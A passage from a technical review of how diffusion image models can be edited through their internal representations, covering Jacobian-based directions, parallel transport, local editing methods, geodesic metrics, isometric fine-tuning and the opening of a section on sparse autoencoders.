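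An example with two numbers on each side shows how this works. Let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first number of the noisy image by 1 moves the bottleneck by $(2, 0)$, a distance of 2. Raising the second number by 1 moves it by $(1, 1)$, a distance of about 1.41. A change of length 1 that mixes the two can move the bottleneck farther than either. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are about 5.24 and 0.76, and their square roots, about 2.29 and 0.87, are the singular values of $J$.

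| Quantity | Value | Meaning for an edit |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | (0.85, 0.53) | The pattern to add to the noisy image for the greatest effect |
| $\sigma_1$ | 2.29 | A step of 0.1 along $v_1$ moves the bottleneck by 0.229 |
| $u_1$ | (0.97, 0.23) | The direction in which the bottleneck then moves |
| $v_2$ | (−0.53, 0.85) | The pattern with the least effect |
| $\sigma_2$ | 0.87 | A step of 0.1 along $v_2$ moves the bottleneck by 0.087 |

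A step along $v_1$ moves the bottleneck 2.6 times as far as an equal step along $v_2$. The vector $-v_1$ has the same pullback length as $v_1$, so each direction gives a pair of opposite edits, such as older and younger. The singular values in the table measure only the size of an edit's effect, not what it changes in the image, so the researchers looked at the edited pictures to name each direction.

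### Finding the directions without writing down the matrix

For a face model with 32,768 numbers in its bottleneck, $J$ has about 6.4 billion entries. In an earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) made the matrix smaller by summing each feature over all positions in the bottleneck grid, which discards information about where in the picture the feature occurs.

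The later paper keeps the whole bottleneck and uses a form of the power method taken from Haas and colleagues. The method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $J^\top J$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Starting from $(1, 0)$ in the example above, the first three rounds give (0.89, 0.45), (0.86, 0.51) and (0.85, 0.52). Each round multiplies the ratio of the vector's unwanted part to its leading part by about $0.76/5.24$, or 0.15.

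Neither multiplication requires the full matrix. The product $Jv$ is the rate at which the bottleneck changes as $x_t$ moves along $v$, and multiplying by $J^\top$ uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training. To find several directions, the algorithm updates several vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular. Finding fifty directions takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three directions takes about ten seconds.

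### Making the edit

To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues invert it with DDIM to get $x_T$, run the model down to the chosen timestep, find the directions there, change $x_t$ along one of them and let the model finish. Simply adding $\gamma v$ sometimes gives a noisy picture, so they use what they call x-space guidance:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

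The term in brackets is the change that $v$ causes in the noise estimate. The team reports that this gives similar edits with fewer flaws, but says it doesn't know why. A result in their earlier paper may partly explain it. Near $t = T$, the noise estimate moves almost exactly along $v$, with a factor of about 0.99, so guidance and simple addition must give nearly the same result there. The two methods differed more at $0.6T$.

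The most informative control added a random vector to $x_t$, which badly distorted the picture in both a face model and Stable Diffusion. Projecting the same kind of vector onto the span of the 50 directions produced sensible changes, such as a new pose, without the distortion. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, though it comes from example pictures. It also suggests that the individual singular vectors are not special, because a random mixture of them makes a sensible edit too, and the ranking and the requirement that the axes be perpendicular determine which axes are chosen.

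These results show that changing the noisy image $x_t$ can steer the output. They are weaker evidence about the bottleneck's role, because the altered $x_t$ also reaches the decoder through the skip connections. A direction could have a large effect on $h_t$ and still change the picture mainly through those connections.

### Moving a direction to another image

Since $J$ depends on $x_t$, each image has its own directions. Someone who wants to give ten people curly hair would have to search each image's list of directions for the one that curls hair. Park and colleagues avoid this by transferring a direction from one image to another through the bottleneck.

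On a curved surface, parallel transport moves an arrow along a path in many small steps, turning it as little as possible while keeping it tangent to the surface. Because the team treats the bottleneck as flat, a single projection replaces all the small steps. Let the columns of $U'$ and $V'$ be the new image's own vectors $u'_i$ and $v'_i$. The algorithm in the earlier paper is then

$$u' = U'U'^\top u, \qquad v' = V'U'^\top \frac{u'}{\lVert u'\rVert}$$

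To reuse an edit on a new image, the method approximates the old bottleneck direction $u$ by a weighted sum of the new image's bottleneck directions $u'_i$. It then uses the same weights to combine the corresponding directions $v'_i$, and applies the result to the new noisy image.

How well this works depends on how closely the two tangent spaces are aligned. If $u$ makes an angle of 30° with the new tangent space, the projection keeps 87% of its length. At 80° it keeps only 17%, and the rescaling then restores it to full length, whether or not it still corresponds to curly hair.

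To compare whole subspaces, the team uses the geodesic distance

$$D_{\text{geo}} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \theta_k^2}$$

The principal angles $\theta_k$ come from pairing the directions of the two subspaces as closely as possible. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already paired. The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and about 11.1 for two completely perpendicular 50-dimensional subspaces.

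### How the directions change as the picture forms

Park and colleagues measured the spatial frequencies in the top ten directions of 20 images and found that broad, blurry patterns dominated early in generation and fine patterns later. The edits also became finer. In the later paper, edits at $t = T$ changed age or species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed facial expression or the colour of a dog's nose.

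A few directions also account for much more of the bottleneck's response early in generation than later. In the earlier paper, reaching half the total took about 25 directions at $t = T$ and about 100 at $0.25T$.

The tangent spaces of different images also become less alike during generation. In the later paper, the geodesic distance between them, averaged over all pairs of 15 samples, was smallest at $t = T$ and grew as generation went on. Consistent with this, a direction moved from one face to another gave the same kind of edit at $t = T$ but unsatisfactory results at $0.6T$.

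At $t = T$, the leading directions of 100 samples matched each other much better than random vectors did. Some agreement is expected at this step, because every input is still pure noise with the same statistics. Averaging the matching directions gave "global" directions, which changed age, rotation or fur in the same way in different pictures.

The later divergence is a problem for fine attributes such as expressions, which respond to edits around $0.6T$, where this method no longer transfers well. Yet Kwon and colleagues could make many people smile with one bottleneck shift. These results are compatible because the directions to which the bottleneck is most sensitive can differ from face to face while a less prominent smile direction stays the same.

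Park and colleagues also compared each model's tangent spaces at different timesteps. These stayed fairly similar throughout generation in models trained on the CelebA-HQ portraits, whereas they differed much more in the ImageNet model. The team attributes this to the complexity of the training data. But the faces in the portraits are also aligned with one another, and the comparison does not separate the effect of alignment from that of simpler data. Either way, a direction that works at every timestep in a face model may not work at every timestep in a model trained on varied photographs.

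The earlier paper used the same distance to test whether the space of noisy images is curved. For 50 pairs of images, the team moved from one noisy image to the other in small steps and added up the distances between successive tangent spaces. The average total was 10.29 along a straight line, 7.69 along an arc that preserves length, and 5.98 along a path built by repeatedly transporting a direction and taking a small step.

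The team concludes that the space is curved, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Large grids of random noise all have nearly the same length, and the midpoint of a straight line between two unrelated grids is about 29% shorter than either grid, so the straight path gives the network inputs it doesn't normally receive.

### What the prompt changes

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the encoder through cross-attention, so it also affects $J$. Park and colleagues compared the tangent spaces produced by 50 random captions from MS-COCO, a photograph dataset. Captions with high CLIP similarity gave similar tangent spaces. This relationship was strongest early in generation, and from about $0.7T$ onwards the distances between different captions' tangent spaces shrank.

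The team takes this to mean that the text has less influence on the later steps. The measurement supports this for the encoder but does not cover the decoder, where the prompt could still affect the picture.

A prompt can also help choose the edit. When the team used the word "lion" to compute the directions, all the leading ones made the pictured animal more like a lion. "Zebra" also gave nearly identical edits, but the edits for "chimpanzee" differed from each other. The team did not use the word when inverting the photograph or generating the new picture, so the change to $x_t$ alone was enough to introduce the lion, even though $x_t$ is still mostly noise at those timesteps.

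### Where it goes wrong

Some directions change two attributes at once. A direction that adds a beard also turned a woman into a man, and in the earlier paper, one that lengthens hair turned a man into a woman. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which show few bearded women. The method cannot separate two attributes that tend to change together in the bottleneck, and making the directions perpendicular in $x_t$ does not help if a single direction already changes both.

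In Stable Diffusion, moving along some directions had little effect at first and then changed the image abruptly. A Jacobian describes only the effect of small steps, so it cannot predict these later changes. Edits at $t = T$ were worse, causing drastic and unexpected changes, except in landscapes with no main subject.

Some prompts that described a pose or an action changed the subject's identity, and others altered the background. Edits that needed a very different body shape, such as turning a giraffe into a tiger, often failed. The team attributes these failures to the method amplifying or weakening signals already present in $x_t$, which limits how much the result can differ from the original.

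### From the bottleneck to the output

Haas and colleagues use a Jacobian from the other half of the network. They hold $x_t$ fixed and measure how the predicted noise responds to the bottleneck:

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

The leading right singular vectors of $J_t$, the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to $h_t$, are the directions in which a small change to $h_t$ changes the noise estimate the most. These directions also change the predicted picture the most. With $x_t$ fixed, the predicted picture depends on $h_t$ only through the noise estimate, so its Jacobian is $J_t$ multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.

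| | Park and colleagues | Haas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | From noisy image to bottleneck | From bottleneck to predicted noise |
| Part of the network | Encoder | Decoder |
| Where the edit goes | $x_t$ | $h_t$ |
| When | At one timestep | At every timestep |

This is better evidence about the bottleneck, because the edit is applied there while the skip connections still carry the original features at that step. The directions opened and closed eyes, moved the mouth and raised eyebrows. Each direction came from a single face but had a similar effect on other faces without any transport. On models of churches and bedrooms, the changes were again harder to interpret.

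Haas and colleagues got usable directions from principal components. Park and colleagues used nearly the same method as a baseline, but their components mostly changed colours and caused severe distortion. Haas and colleagues computed components separately for each timestep, which may partly explain the difference.

### Confining an edit to one region

An eye is a small part of a portrait, so the directions that change the whole image most are seldom specific to the eyes. Haas and colleagues therefore multiply the predicted noise by a mask that is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, then compute the Jacobian of the masked output. Its leading directions have the greatest effect inside the region. However, the calculation ignores changes outside the region, so a direction that moves the lips may also change the cheeks.

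Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, address this by comparing the Jacobians of all the regions. They split each one into two parts,

$$J^{(i)} \approx C^{(i)} + A^{(i)}$$

The joint parts $C^{(i)}$ share a set of bottleneck directions, and each individual part $A^{(i)}$ uses only directions perpendicular to that set. The method allows 30 joint directions and five individual ones per region. Editing along a joint direction affected the whole face, for example by changing the eyes and mouth together or the person's gender. The individual directions mainly changed the chosen region.

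They tested four edits on 5,000 CelebA-HQ portraits, using directions from a single photograph. The table gives the pixel change outside the region divided by the change inside it, so lower is better.

| Edit | Haas and colleagues, no mask | Masked Jacobian | Individual part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes | 5.18 | 3.66 | 2.87 |
| Smile | 4.30 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Red lips | 6.61 | 4.32 | 3.26 |
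| Gaze | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.07 |

The mask makes edits more local, and removing the joint directions makes them more local still. But even the best edits changed the rest of the picture about three times as much as the target, partly because the rest of the picture is much larger, so small changes spread over it add up.

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models*, use a simpler correction that subtracts from the region's Jacobian the part it shares with the Jacobian of the rest of the image. For smiles on 500 portraits, similarity to the original person, measured with a face recognition model, was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for Haas and colleagues' method. Both methods changed the pixels by about the same amount overall, so the gain did not come from weaker edits. The method found no useful directions for very small regions, such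 as a single tooth, and offered no clear advantage for attributes that involve the whole face.

All these methods edit the image through a bottleneck shared by the whole picture. They need a correction, which suggests that the directions for neighbouring parts of a face overlap in the bottleneck.

### Leaving the bottleneck out

LOCO Edit, the method in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the predicted clean image $P_t$ instead of relying on the bottleneck. It therefore also works on models without a U-Net.

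They found that this Jacobian has low rank in the middle of generation, so only a small fraction of the directions in $x_t$ have much effect on the predicted picture. Between $t = 0.7$ and $t = 0.2$, where $t = 1$ is pure noise and $t = 0$ is the finished image, fewer than a tenth of the directions accounted for about 98% of the total squared effect. This held for a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, for transformers trained on faces and on ImageNet, and for the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF. The rank was close to full near pure noise and near the finished image.

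Differentiating the formula for $P_t$ shows what happens to the other directions:

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(I - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

Most steps $v$ leave the predicted picture unchanged. For these steps, $\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}v = v/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, so the whole step goes into the noise estimate. The noise estimate's Jacobian is therefore a poor guide to editing, because it has high rank exactly where the predicted picture's Jacobian has low rank. The choice of which output to differentiate matters for changes to $x_t$, although it did not matter for Haas and colleagues' changes to $h_t$.

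The predicted picture also responds almost linearly. At about $t = 0.7$, it stayed close to the straight-line approximation even for steps of length 40, which is large compared with the length of a noisy CIFAR-10 image, roughly 55. This test is fairly easy to pass, because both sides of the comparison include the unedited prediction, so they will agree whenever the step has little effect.

Chen and colleagues prove both properties for an idealised case in which images lie in several flat, low-dimensional subspaces that are perpendicular to each other. The best possible prediction is then a weighted average of the projections of $x_t$ onto those subspaces. Its Jacobian has rank at most the subspaces' combined dimension, and the error of the linear approximation shrinks as noise increases. The theorem makes low rank plausible for real photographs, although these are unlikely to fall into perpendicular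 flat subspaces. The team acknowledges that it doesn't predict the high rank near pure noise.

For an edit, the team inverts a photograph to a point between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.7$ and masks the region of interest. It takes one of the top five directions $v$ for that region, along with the top five directions for everything outside, which form the columns of $\bar V$. It then removes the overlap,

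$$v_p = (I - \bar V \bar V^\top)\,v$$

and adds a multiple of $v_p$ to $x_t$ once. Low rank keeps this cheap, since a few directions capture most of what could disturb the rest of the picture.

Human assessors judged whether each edit changed the target and left unrelated parts alone. LOCO Edit succeeded in 80% of cases, Asyrp in 47%, and Park and colleagues' method in 32%. The success rates for applying the directions to other images were 91%, 58% and 14% respectively. The test favours LOCO Edit, which receives a mask, over methods that look for changes to the whole picture.

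The 91% is still surprising because it comes from the same part of generation where Park and colleagues found that transfer fails. That failure may therefore come from the bottleneck's tangent spaces, or from moving directions between them, rather than from the noisy images themselves.

The directions may also work for a simpler reason. Those for eyes, lips and noses look like the features themselves, in the places where they usually appear. Each is closer to a stencil than to an abstract concept, and the photographs are mostly centred. The directions still worked when a feature's position and shape differed moderately, but they had almost no effect on pictures that lacked the feature.

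In the appendix's comparison on the CIFAR-10 model, changing the bottleneck $h_t$ with the noisy image $x_t$ held fixed affected the predicted picture far less than changing $x_t$ did. This would be expected if much of the information passes through the skip connections. It is hard to say how much, because a unit step in the bottleneck is not equivalent to a unit step in the noisy image.

### Which map to differentiate

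Later methods apply the same procedure to other functions. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) uses a map to the network's hidden state to transfer artistic styles, and finds that the leading direction alone works nearly as well as several. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) differentiates the noise estimate with respect to the conditioning input, such as a prompt, to find changes that give more varied images. *GeoEdit* (2026) perturbs the input slightly many times, records how the output moves, and uses the principal components of those movements as the tangent space, which avoids computing derivatives.

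A direction ranks high when it causes a large change in a function's output, so the ranking depends on which function one differentiates and at which timestep. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) applies the pullback metric to the decoder that turns a compressed grid into pixels. The largest singular values there appear to correspond to fine detail such as edges and textures, whereas the leading directions at the start of Park and colleagues' process change age or species. A high rank is therefore no evidence that a direction is a concept.

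## Are concepts straight directions or regions of a curved space?

Adding a single vector at the bottleneck can make many faces smile, which suggests that the model represents a smile as a straight direction. The set of realistic images may still be curved.

Suppose the realistic images are the points on a circle of radius 1, and the concept is "lies to the right". The first coordinate measures this exactly, so the concept is a straight direction. But adding the vector (1, 0) to the point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The step leaves the circle only because the circle is curved, and shrinking the result back to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), a realistic image that lies to the right.

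### What would count as evidence

| If a concept is | one should find that |
|---|---|
| One direction | a fixed vector edits new images as well as vectors fitted to each image |
| A direction that varies with the image | fitted vectors do clearly better at the same edit strength |
| A bounded region with curved routes into it | from some images every straight path fails, even after a correction like the one above, and a curved path succeeds |

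A direction also defines a region, made up of all activations beyond some point along a vector, so the shape of the region is what matters. One could test this shape by taking two activations that both produce smiles and checking whether the points between them do too. Seeing a picture break when $\gamma$ gets very large is less informative, because a long enough step in any direction gives an out-of-distribution activation.

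### Why shortest paths can turn into cross-fades

A geodesic is a shortest path under a given metric. If the metric reflects the shape of the data, a geodesic between two portraits should pass through other plausible portraits. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the most obvious metric for a diffusion model does not reflect the shape of the data.

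That metric pulls back the distance between finished images through the deterministic sampler, which turns each starting noise $x_T$ into one picture $x_0(x_T)$. Let $\gamma(s)$ be a path through the noise, with $s$ running from 0 to 1, and let $J$ be the sampler's Jacobian. By the chain rule, the path's length is

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\lVert J\,\gamma'(s)\rVert\,ds=\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{d}{ds}\,x_0(\gamma(s))\right\rVert ds$$

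The right-hand side is the length, in pixel space, of the sequence of finished pictures. No sequence from picture $a$ to picture $b$ can be shorter than the straight segment $(1-s)\,a+s\,b$, which is a cross-fade. The proof assumes that the sampler is a bijection, so every grid of pixels comes from exactly one noise grid. Some path through the noise therefore decodes to the cross-fade, and that path is the geodesic. Its midpoint decodes to a double exposure of two faces, which the model would almost never generate, but the metric does not depend on how probable the corresponding noise is.

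GANs avoid this problem because they can produce only images that lie on a thin surface within pixel space, so a path between two of their pictures has to follow that surface. In a diffusion model, the path can always cross-fade from one picture to the other.

### Measuring the change in what a noisy image could become

Karczewski and colleagues instead use the denoising distribution $p(x_0\,|\,x_t)$, the distribution of clean images that a noisy image could have come from. The Fisher-Rao metric measures the length of a small step by how much it changes this distribution. At $t=T$ the metric is useless, because pure noise is compatible with every image and all distances shrink to almost nothing. They therefore treat the timestep as another coordinate and measure paths through the space of pairs $(x_t,t)$, which they call spacetime.

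The Fisher-Rao length of a move depends on the noise level. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability. At $\alpha_t=0.25$, moving the noisy value from −1 to 1 raises the probability that the clean value is 1 from 21% to 79%, and the move has length 1.24. At $\alpha_t=0.01$, where there is more noise, the same move raises the probability only from 45% to 55% and has length 0.20.

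Such lengths are normally hard to compute for images. Karczewski and colleagues show that the denoising distributions form an exponential family, a class of distributions for which the calculation simplifies. For a path divided into points $n=0,1,2,\dots$, the length is approximately

$$\sum_n\sqrt{(\eta_{n+1}-\eta_n)\cdot(\mu_{n+1}-\mu_n)}$$

$$\eta=\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,x_t,\;-\frac{\alpha_t}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right),\qquad \mu=\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_0|x_t],\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_0\rVert^2\,|\,x_t\big]\Big)$$

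The first part of $\mu$ is the predicted picture $P_t$, and the second takes one extra derivative calculation, so there is no need to generate images along the way. Along the geodesic between two photographs, noise increases until the features specific to the first are lost, then decreases as those of the second appear. The less alike the photographs are, the noisier the middle of the path.

The strongest test used a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, whose shape the team described with two angles. Each method had to find paths between two stable shapes without passing through high-energy ones. Over 1,000 paths, the highest energy reached averaged 37.4 for the geodesic method, close to the lower bound of 36.4, and 42.5 for the best competing method. The competing method also needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations, while the geodesic method needed 32 million, including those for its training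 data. Because the molecule's energy landscape is known, one can see that the curved path avoids the improbable region.

The results on images are harder to interpret. Across 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, geodesic length had a correlation of −0.07 with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, and 0.53 with SSIM, which compares local structure. The team did not test attributes such as smiling. The method also becomes unstable near clean images, where the distances grow without limit, so its endpoints have to keep some noise.

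### Does the objection apply to h-space?

The proof does not carry over directly to Park and colleagues' metric, because their map from the noisy image to the smaller bottleneck is not a bijection. But the chain rule still applies, so the length of a path through $x_t$ equals the length of the path it traces in the bottleneck. Because Park and colleagues treat the bottleneck as flat, the shortest path between two activations there would be a straight segment. If the encoder can produce every activation on that segment, geodesics are straight in the bottleneck because of the flatness assumption, and their straightness is no evidence about concepts. If it can't, geodesics must bend around the missing activations, and the metric reflects something of the data's shape. Nobody in this group of studies has checked which is the case.

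Even in the first case, the result is milder than a cross-fade, since straight shifts in the bottleneck can change a smile gradually. The objection also doesn't apply to most of Park and colleagues' edits, because they choose a direction at a single noisy image and the theorem is about long paths between two images.

### Paths that stay near realistic images

*Be Tangential to Manifold* also pulls back a straight-line distance through a map between spaces of the same dimension, but its map is the score, $s_\theta=-\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. The squared length of a step $v$ is $\lVert J_s v\rVert^2$, where $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the score. The score changes much less along the surface of realistic images than away from it, so steps along the surface count as shorter.

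This agrees with the formula behind LOCO Edit. Many steps leave the predicted picture unchanged and alter the noise estimate instead. These steps change the score, so they count as long, and the short steps are the ones that change the picture.

By the same reasoning that led to cross-fades, geodesics under this metric are straight lines in the space of scores. These lines decode to something more useful than cross-fades. The method computes a geodesic by inverting two photographs to $0.6T$ in Stable Diffusion 2.1, joining them with an arc, and adjusting nine points in between to minimise the total squared change in score.

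The study also tested the method on video, where the correct answer is known. It gave the method the first and third of three consecutive frames and compared the method's midpoint with the real second frame. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000.

| Path between the noisy frames | Natural scenes | Human poses | Buildings and interiors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
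| Arc that preserves length | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Through high-density regions | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Smallest change in score | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Whether a curved path is better than a straight line depends on the path and the error measure. By squared error, which penalizes blur only lightly, the straight line beats two of the three curved paths on natural scenes. By LPIPS, it is the worst of the four on every set. The density-based path lost fine detail such as ripples on water, probably because the most likely images tend to be smooth.

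On pairs of CelebA-HQ portraits, the Fréchet Inception Distance was 32.5 for the new path, 36.0 for the density-based path, 37.8 for the arc and 95.7 for the straight line. The comparison with the density-based path is fairer than the one with the arc, because the new method and the density-based method both tune the text embedding. That tuning probably explains why the error in reconstructing the endpoints fell from 0.00040 to 0.00018 on one set of animations, since the choice of path can't affect the endpoints.

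A second experiment bears more directly on concepts. Classifier-free guidance strengthens a prompt by exaggerating the difference it makes to the score, which amounts to a straight push at every step. The correction replaces the push $\Delta s$ with $\Delta\hat{s}$, where

$$(I+\lambda\,J_s^\top J_s)\,\Delta\hat{s}=\Delta s$$

This shrinks the part of the push that leads away from realistic images and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The study generated 30,000 images at each strength.

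| Guidance strength | Fréchet Inception Distance, uncorrected | Corrected | CLIP score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 11.69 | 11.53 | 0.313 |
| 7.5 | 14.29 | 13.81 | 0.314 |
| 12.5 | 17.28 | 16.04 | 0.315 |

The gain grows with the strength of the push, as expected if longer straight steps go further off the surface. The match with the prompt stays the same, so the part of the push that harmed the picture contributed little to the concept.

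### Small steps with repeated corrections

*GeoEdit* applies the same idea to editing. It estimates a local frame of tangent directions from about ten perturbed copies of the image. Each edit takes a small step within this frame and runs five short rounds of adding and removing noise, which pull the image back towards the surface. The method can re-estimate the frame as the image changes. Its theorem bounds the frame's error by terms that grow with the surface's curvature and the size of the perturbations, so the method relies on the surface being nearly flat over short distances.

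On 400 CelebA-HQ portraits, the LPIPS distance between original and edited pictures was 0.08, the same as for LOCO Edit, compared with 0.16 for the pullback method and 0.22 for Asyrp. SSIM, where higher means better preserved, was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for LOCO Edit and 0.68 for Asyrp. Both scores measure how little the picture changed, not whether the intended attribute did, so an edit that did nothing would score perfectly. The gain in speed is clearer, since each additional edit took 0.5 seconds, compared with 18.6 for LOCO Edit.

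The ablation is more revealing, though it consists of example pictures. It followed CLIP's gradient for the prompt "an old male" with and without projecting it onto the frame. Without the projection, the face hardly changed, evidently because most of the raw gradient pointed away from realistic images and the denoising rounds removed it. The rounds can't correct very large steps, however. Steps normally had a size of 5 to 10, and at around 90 the image no longer returned to the surface.

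### Treating the bottleneck as a sphere

*GeoNaviDiff* makes its corrections inside the bottleneck. Adding a vector usually changes the length of $h_t$, and Jeong and colleagues had linked mismatched lengths to distorted pictures. The paper therefore rescales activations to length 1 and treats them as points on a sphere. It describes this as a local model and does not claim that h-space as a whole is spherical.

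The concepts come from StyleGAN2, an older generator in which single internal channels often control one attribute. The method reconstructs a photograph in StyleGAN2, makes a second version with one channel changed, and adds the same noise to both. It records their bottleneck activations in the diffusion model and finds the arc on the sphere from one to the other. Parallel transport then moves the arc's direction to the activation of the real photograph. A network learns to predict the result from the channel, the timestep and the photograph's activation. If $p$ is that activation at length 1, $r$ its original length, $u$ the predicted direction (perpendicular to $p$ and of length 1) and $\theta$ the angle to move, the edited activation is

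$$\tilde{h}_t=r\,(\cos\theta\;p+\sin\theta\;u)$$

The paper compares this with ten other methods. Asyrp, its baseline, adds its shift in a straight line.

| Images | Fréchet Inception Distance, Asyrp | GeoNaviDiff | Change outside the target, Asyrp | GeoNaviDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 53.9 | 26.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Animals | 20.9 | 13.7 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Cars | 28.5 | 18.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

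The margins are large, but the spherical step is only one of several differences. GeoNaviDiff also uses a different source of concepts and a different network, and it calculates the edit at each step from an unedited copy of the photograph, which prevents errors from building up. In the paper's example pictures, adding the spherical step preserves identity and appearance better, and using the unedited copy makes strong edits more stable.

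For any angle below 90°, the spherical step is also equivalent to taking a straight step and then restoring the original length, as in the circle example. Adding the straight vector $r\tan\theta\,u$ to $h_t$ gives an activation in the same direction as $\tilde{h}_t$ but longer by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$, which makes it 15% too long at 30°. Shrinking it to length $r$ gives exactly $\tilde{h}_t$. The formula therefore does not require a smile to follow a curved path, and any benefit from it over a straight step shows that the decoder is sensitive to the length of its input. *FLUID* compared straight edits with length-preserving ones on portraits and found only a small difference.

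### Training a model to be straighter

Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, changed the model instead of the path. An isometry is a map that preserves distances and angles. They fine-tuned diffusion models so that the map from $x_t$ to $h_t$ came closer to one, up to an overall scale. Because large noise grids all have nearly the same length, they treated $x_t$ as a point on a sphere and applied the training only in the noisier half of the process. The added loss is

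$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Tr}(R^2)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Tr}(R)\big]^2}$$

where $R$ is $J^\top J$ adjusted for the sphere's metric. It is lowest when equal steps in every direction move the bottleneck equally far. Without the adjustment, the two-by-two Jacobian used earlier as an example, whose $J^\top J$ has eigenvalues 5.24 and 0.76, would score $28/36$, or 0.78. Two equal eigenvalues would score 0.5. A model that compresses its input can't reach the minimum, since some directions must have zero length, but it can become more even.

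Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the picture changes as one moves through the noise, so lower is smoother.

| Training images | Path length before | After | Fréchet Inception Distance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 648 | 455 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Churches | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Bedrooms | 4,515 | 3,809 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 126 | 101 | 10.2 | 10.5 |

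The spherical metric mattered. With a flat metric and the same loss weight, the path length on CelebA-HQ fell only to 619. A flat metric with ten times the weight reduced it to 441 but raised the Fréchet Inception Distance to 30.3. This supports treating the noise as lying on a sphere. That shape follows from the noise's statistics and doesn't depend on what the images show.

Hahm and colleagues also measured linear separability, which tests how well a flat boundary in the noise space divides images with an attribute from those without it. On CelebA-HQ the score improved from 1.91 to 1.51, where lower is better. In the examples, interpolations between two men no longer passed through a woman, and age and gender were easier to change separately. How straight a concept is in the noise space therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and could differ between two models trained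 on the same faces.

However, fine-tuning straightened the path only modestly. An arc through the noise traced a path in the bottleneck that was 2.67 times as long as the straight distance between its ends before fine-tuning, and 2.50 times as long afterwards. These ratios don't establish that h-space itself is curved, because a path can bend within a flat space.

### Curved images or curved concepts?

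The gains support the claim that straight steps leave the range of realistic images. The guidance correction and GeoEdit's ablation are the best evidence, because each removes the part of a step that leads off the surface while leaving the goal unchanged. Much of the other evidence comes from paths between whole photographs, which differ in many attributes at once, so a smoother path between two portraits is weak evidence about the shape of a single concept such as "smiling".

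None of these studies compares a fixed vector with vectors fitted to each image at the same strength and with the same correction. So if a method both adapts to the image and keeps it realistic, its advantage could come entirely from keeping the image realistic. Fixed vectors work well enough on smiles and on the CIFAR-10 classes to make this a serious possibility.

The case against a single direction is stronger for broader concepts. In the ImageNet model, for example, "orange" seemed to occupy several separate regions, and a vector that leads into one may not lead into the others. But a different straight step can reach each region, so even this example does not show that any concept requires a curved path.

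## What do sparse autoencoders find inside diffusion models?

If the concept "orange" occupies several separate regions of a network's activations, one vector can't represent them all, but a collection of vectors might, with one for whole oranges and another for slices. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a collection without captions or labels. It writes each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers look at the images whose activations use a given vector to work out what it stands for.

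### Why single neurons mislead

The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents stripes as (1, 0), fur as (0, 1) and glasses as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron has the value 0.6 both for a pair of glasses and for faint stripes. Directions that overlap like this interfere, so the scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. Larger layers can fit many more directions with little overlap. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound showing that a layer of 1,280 neurons can fit at least 1.8 million directions of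 length 1 whose dot products with each other never exceed 0.3.

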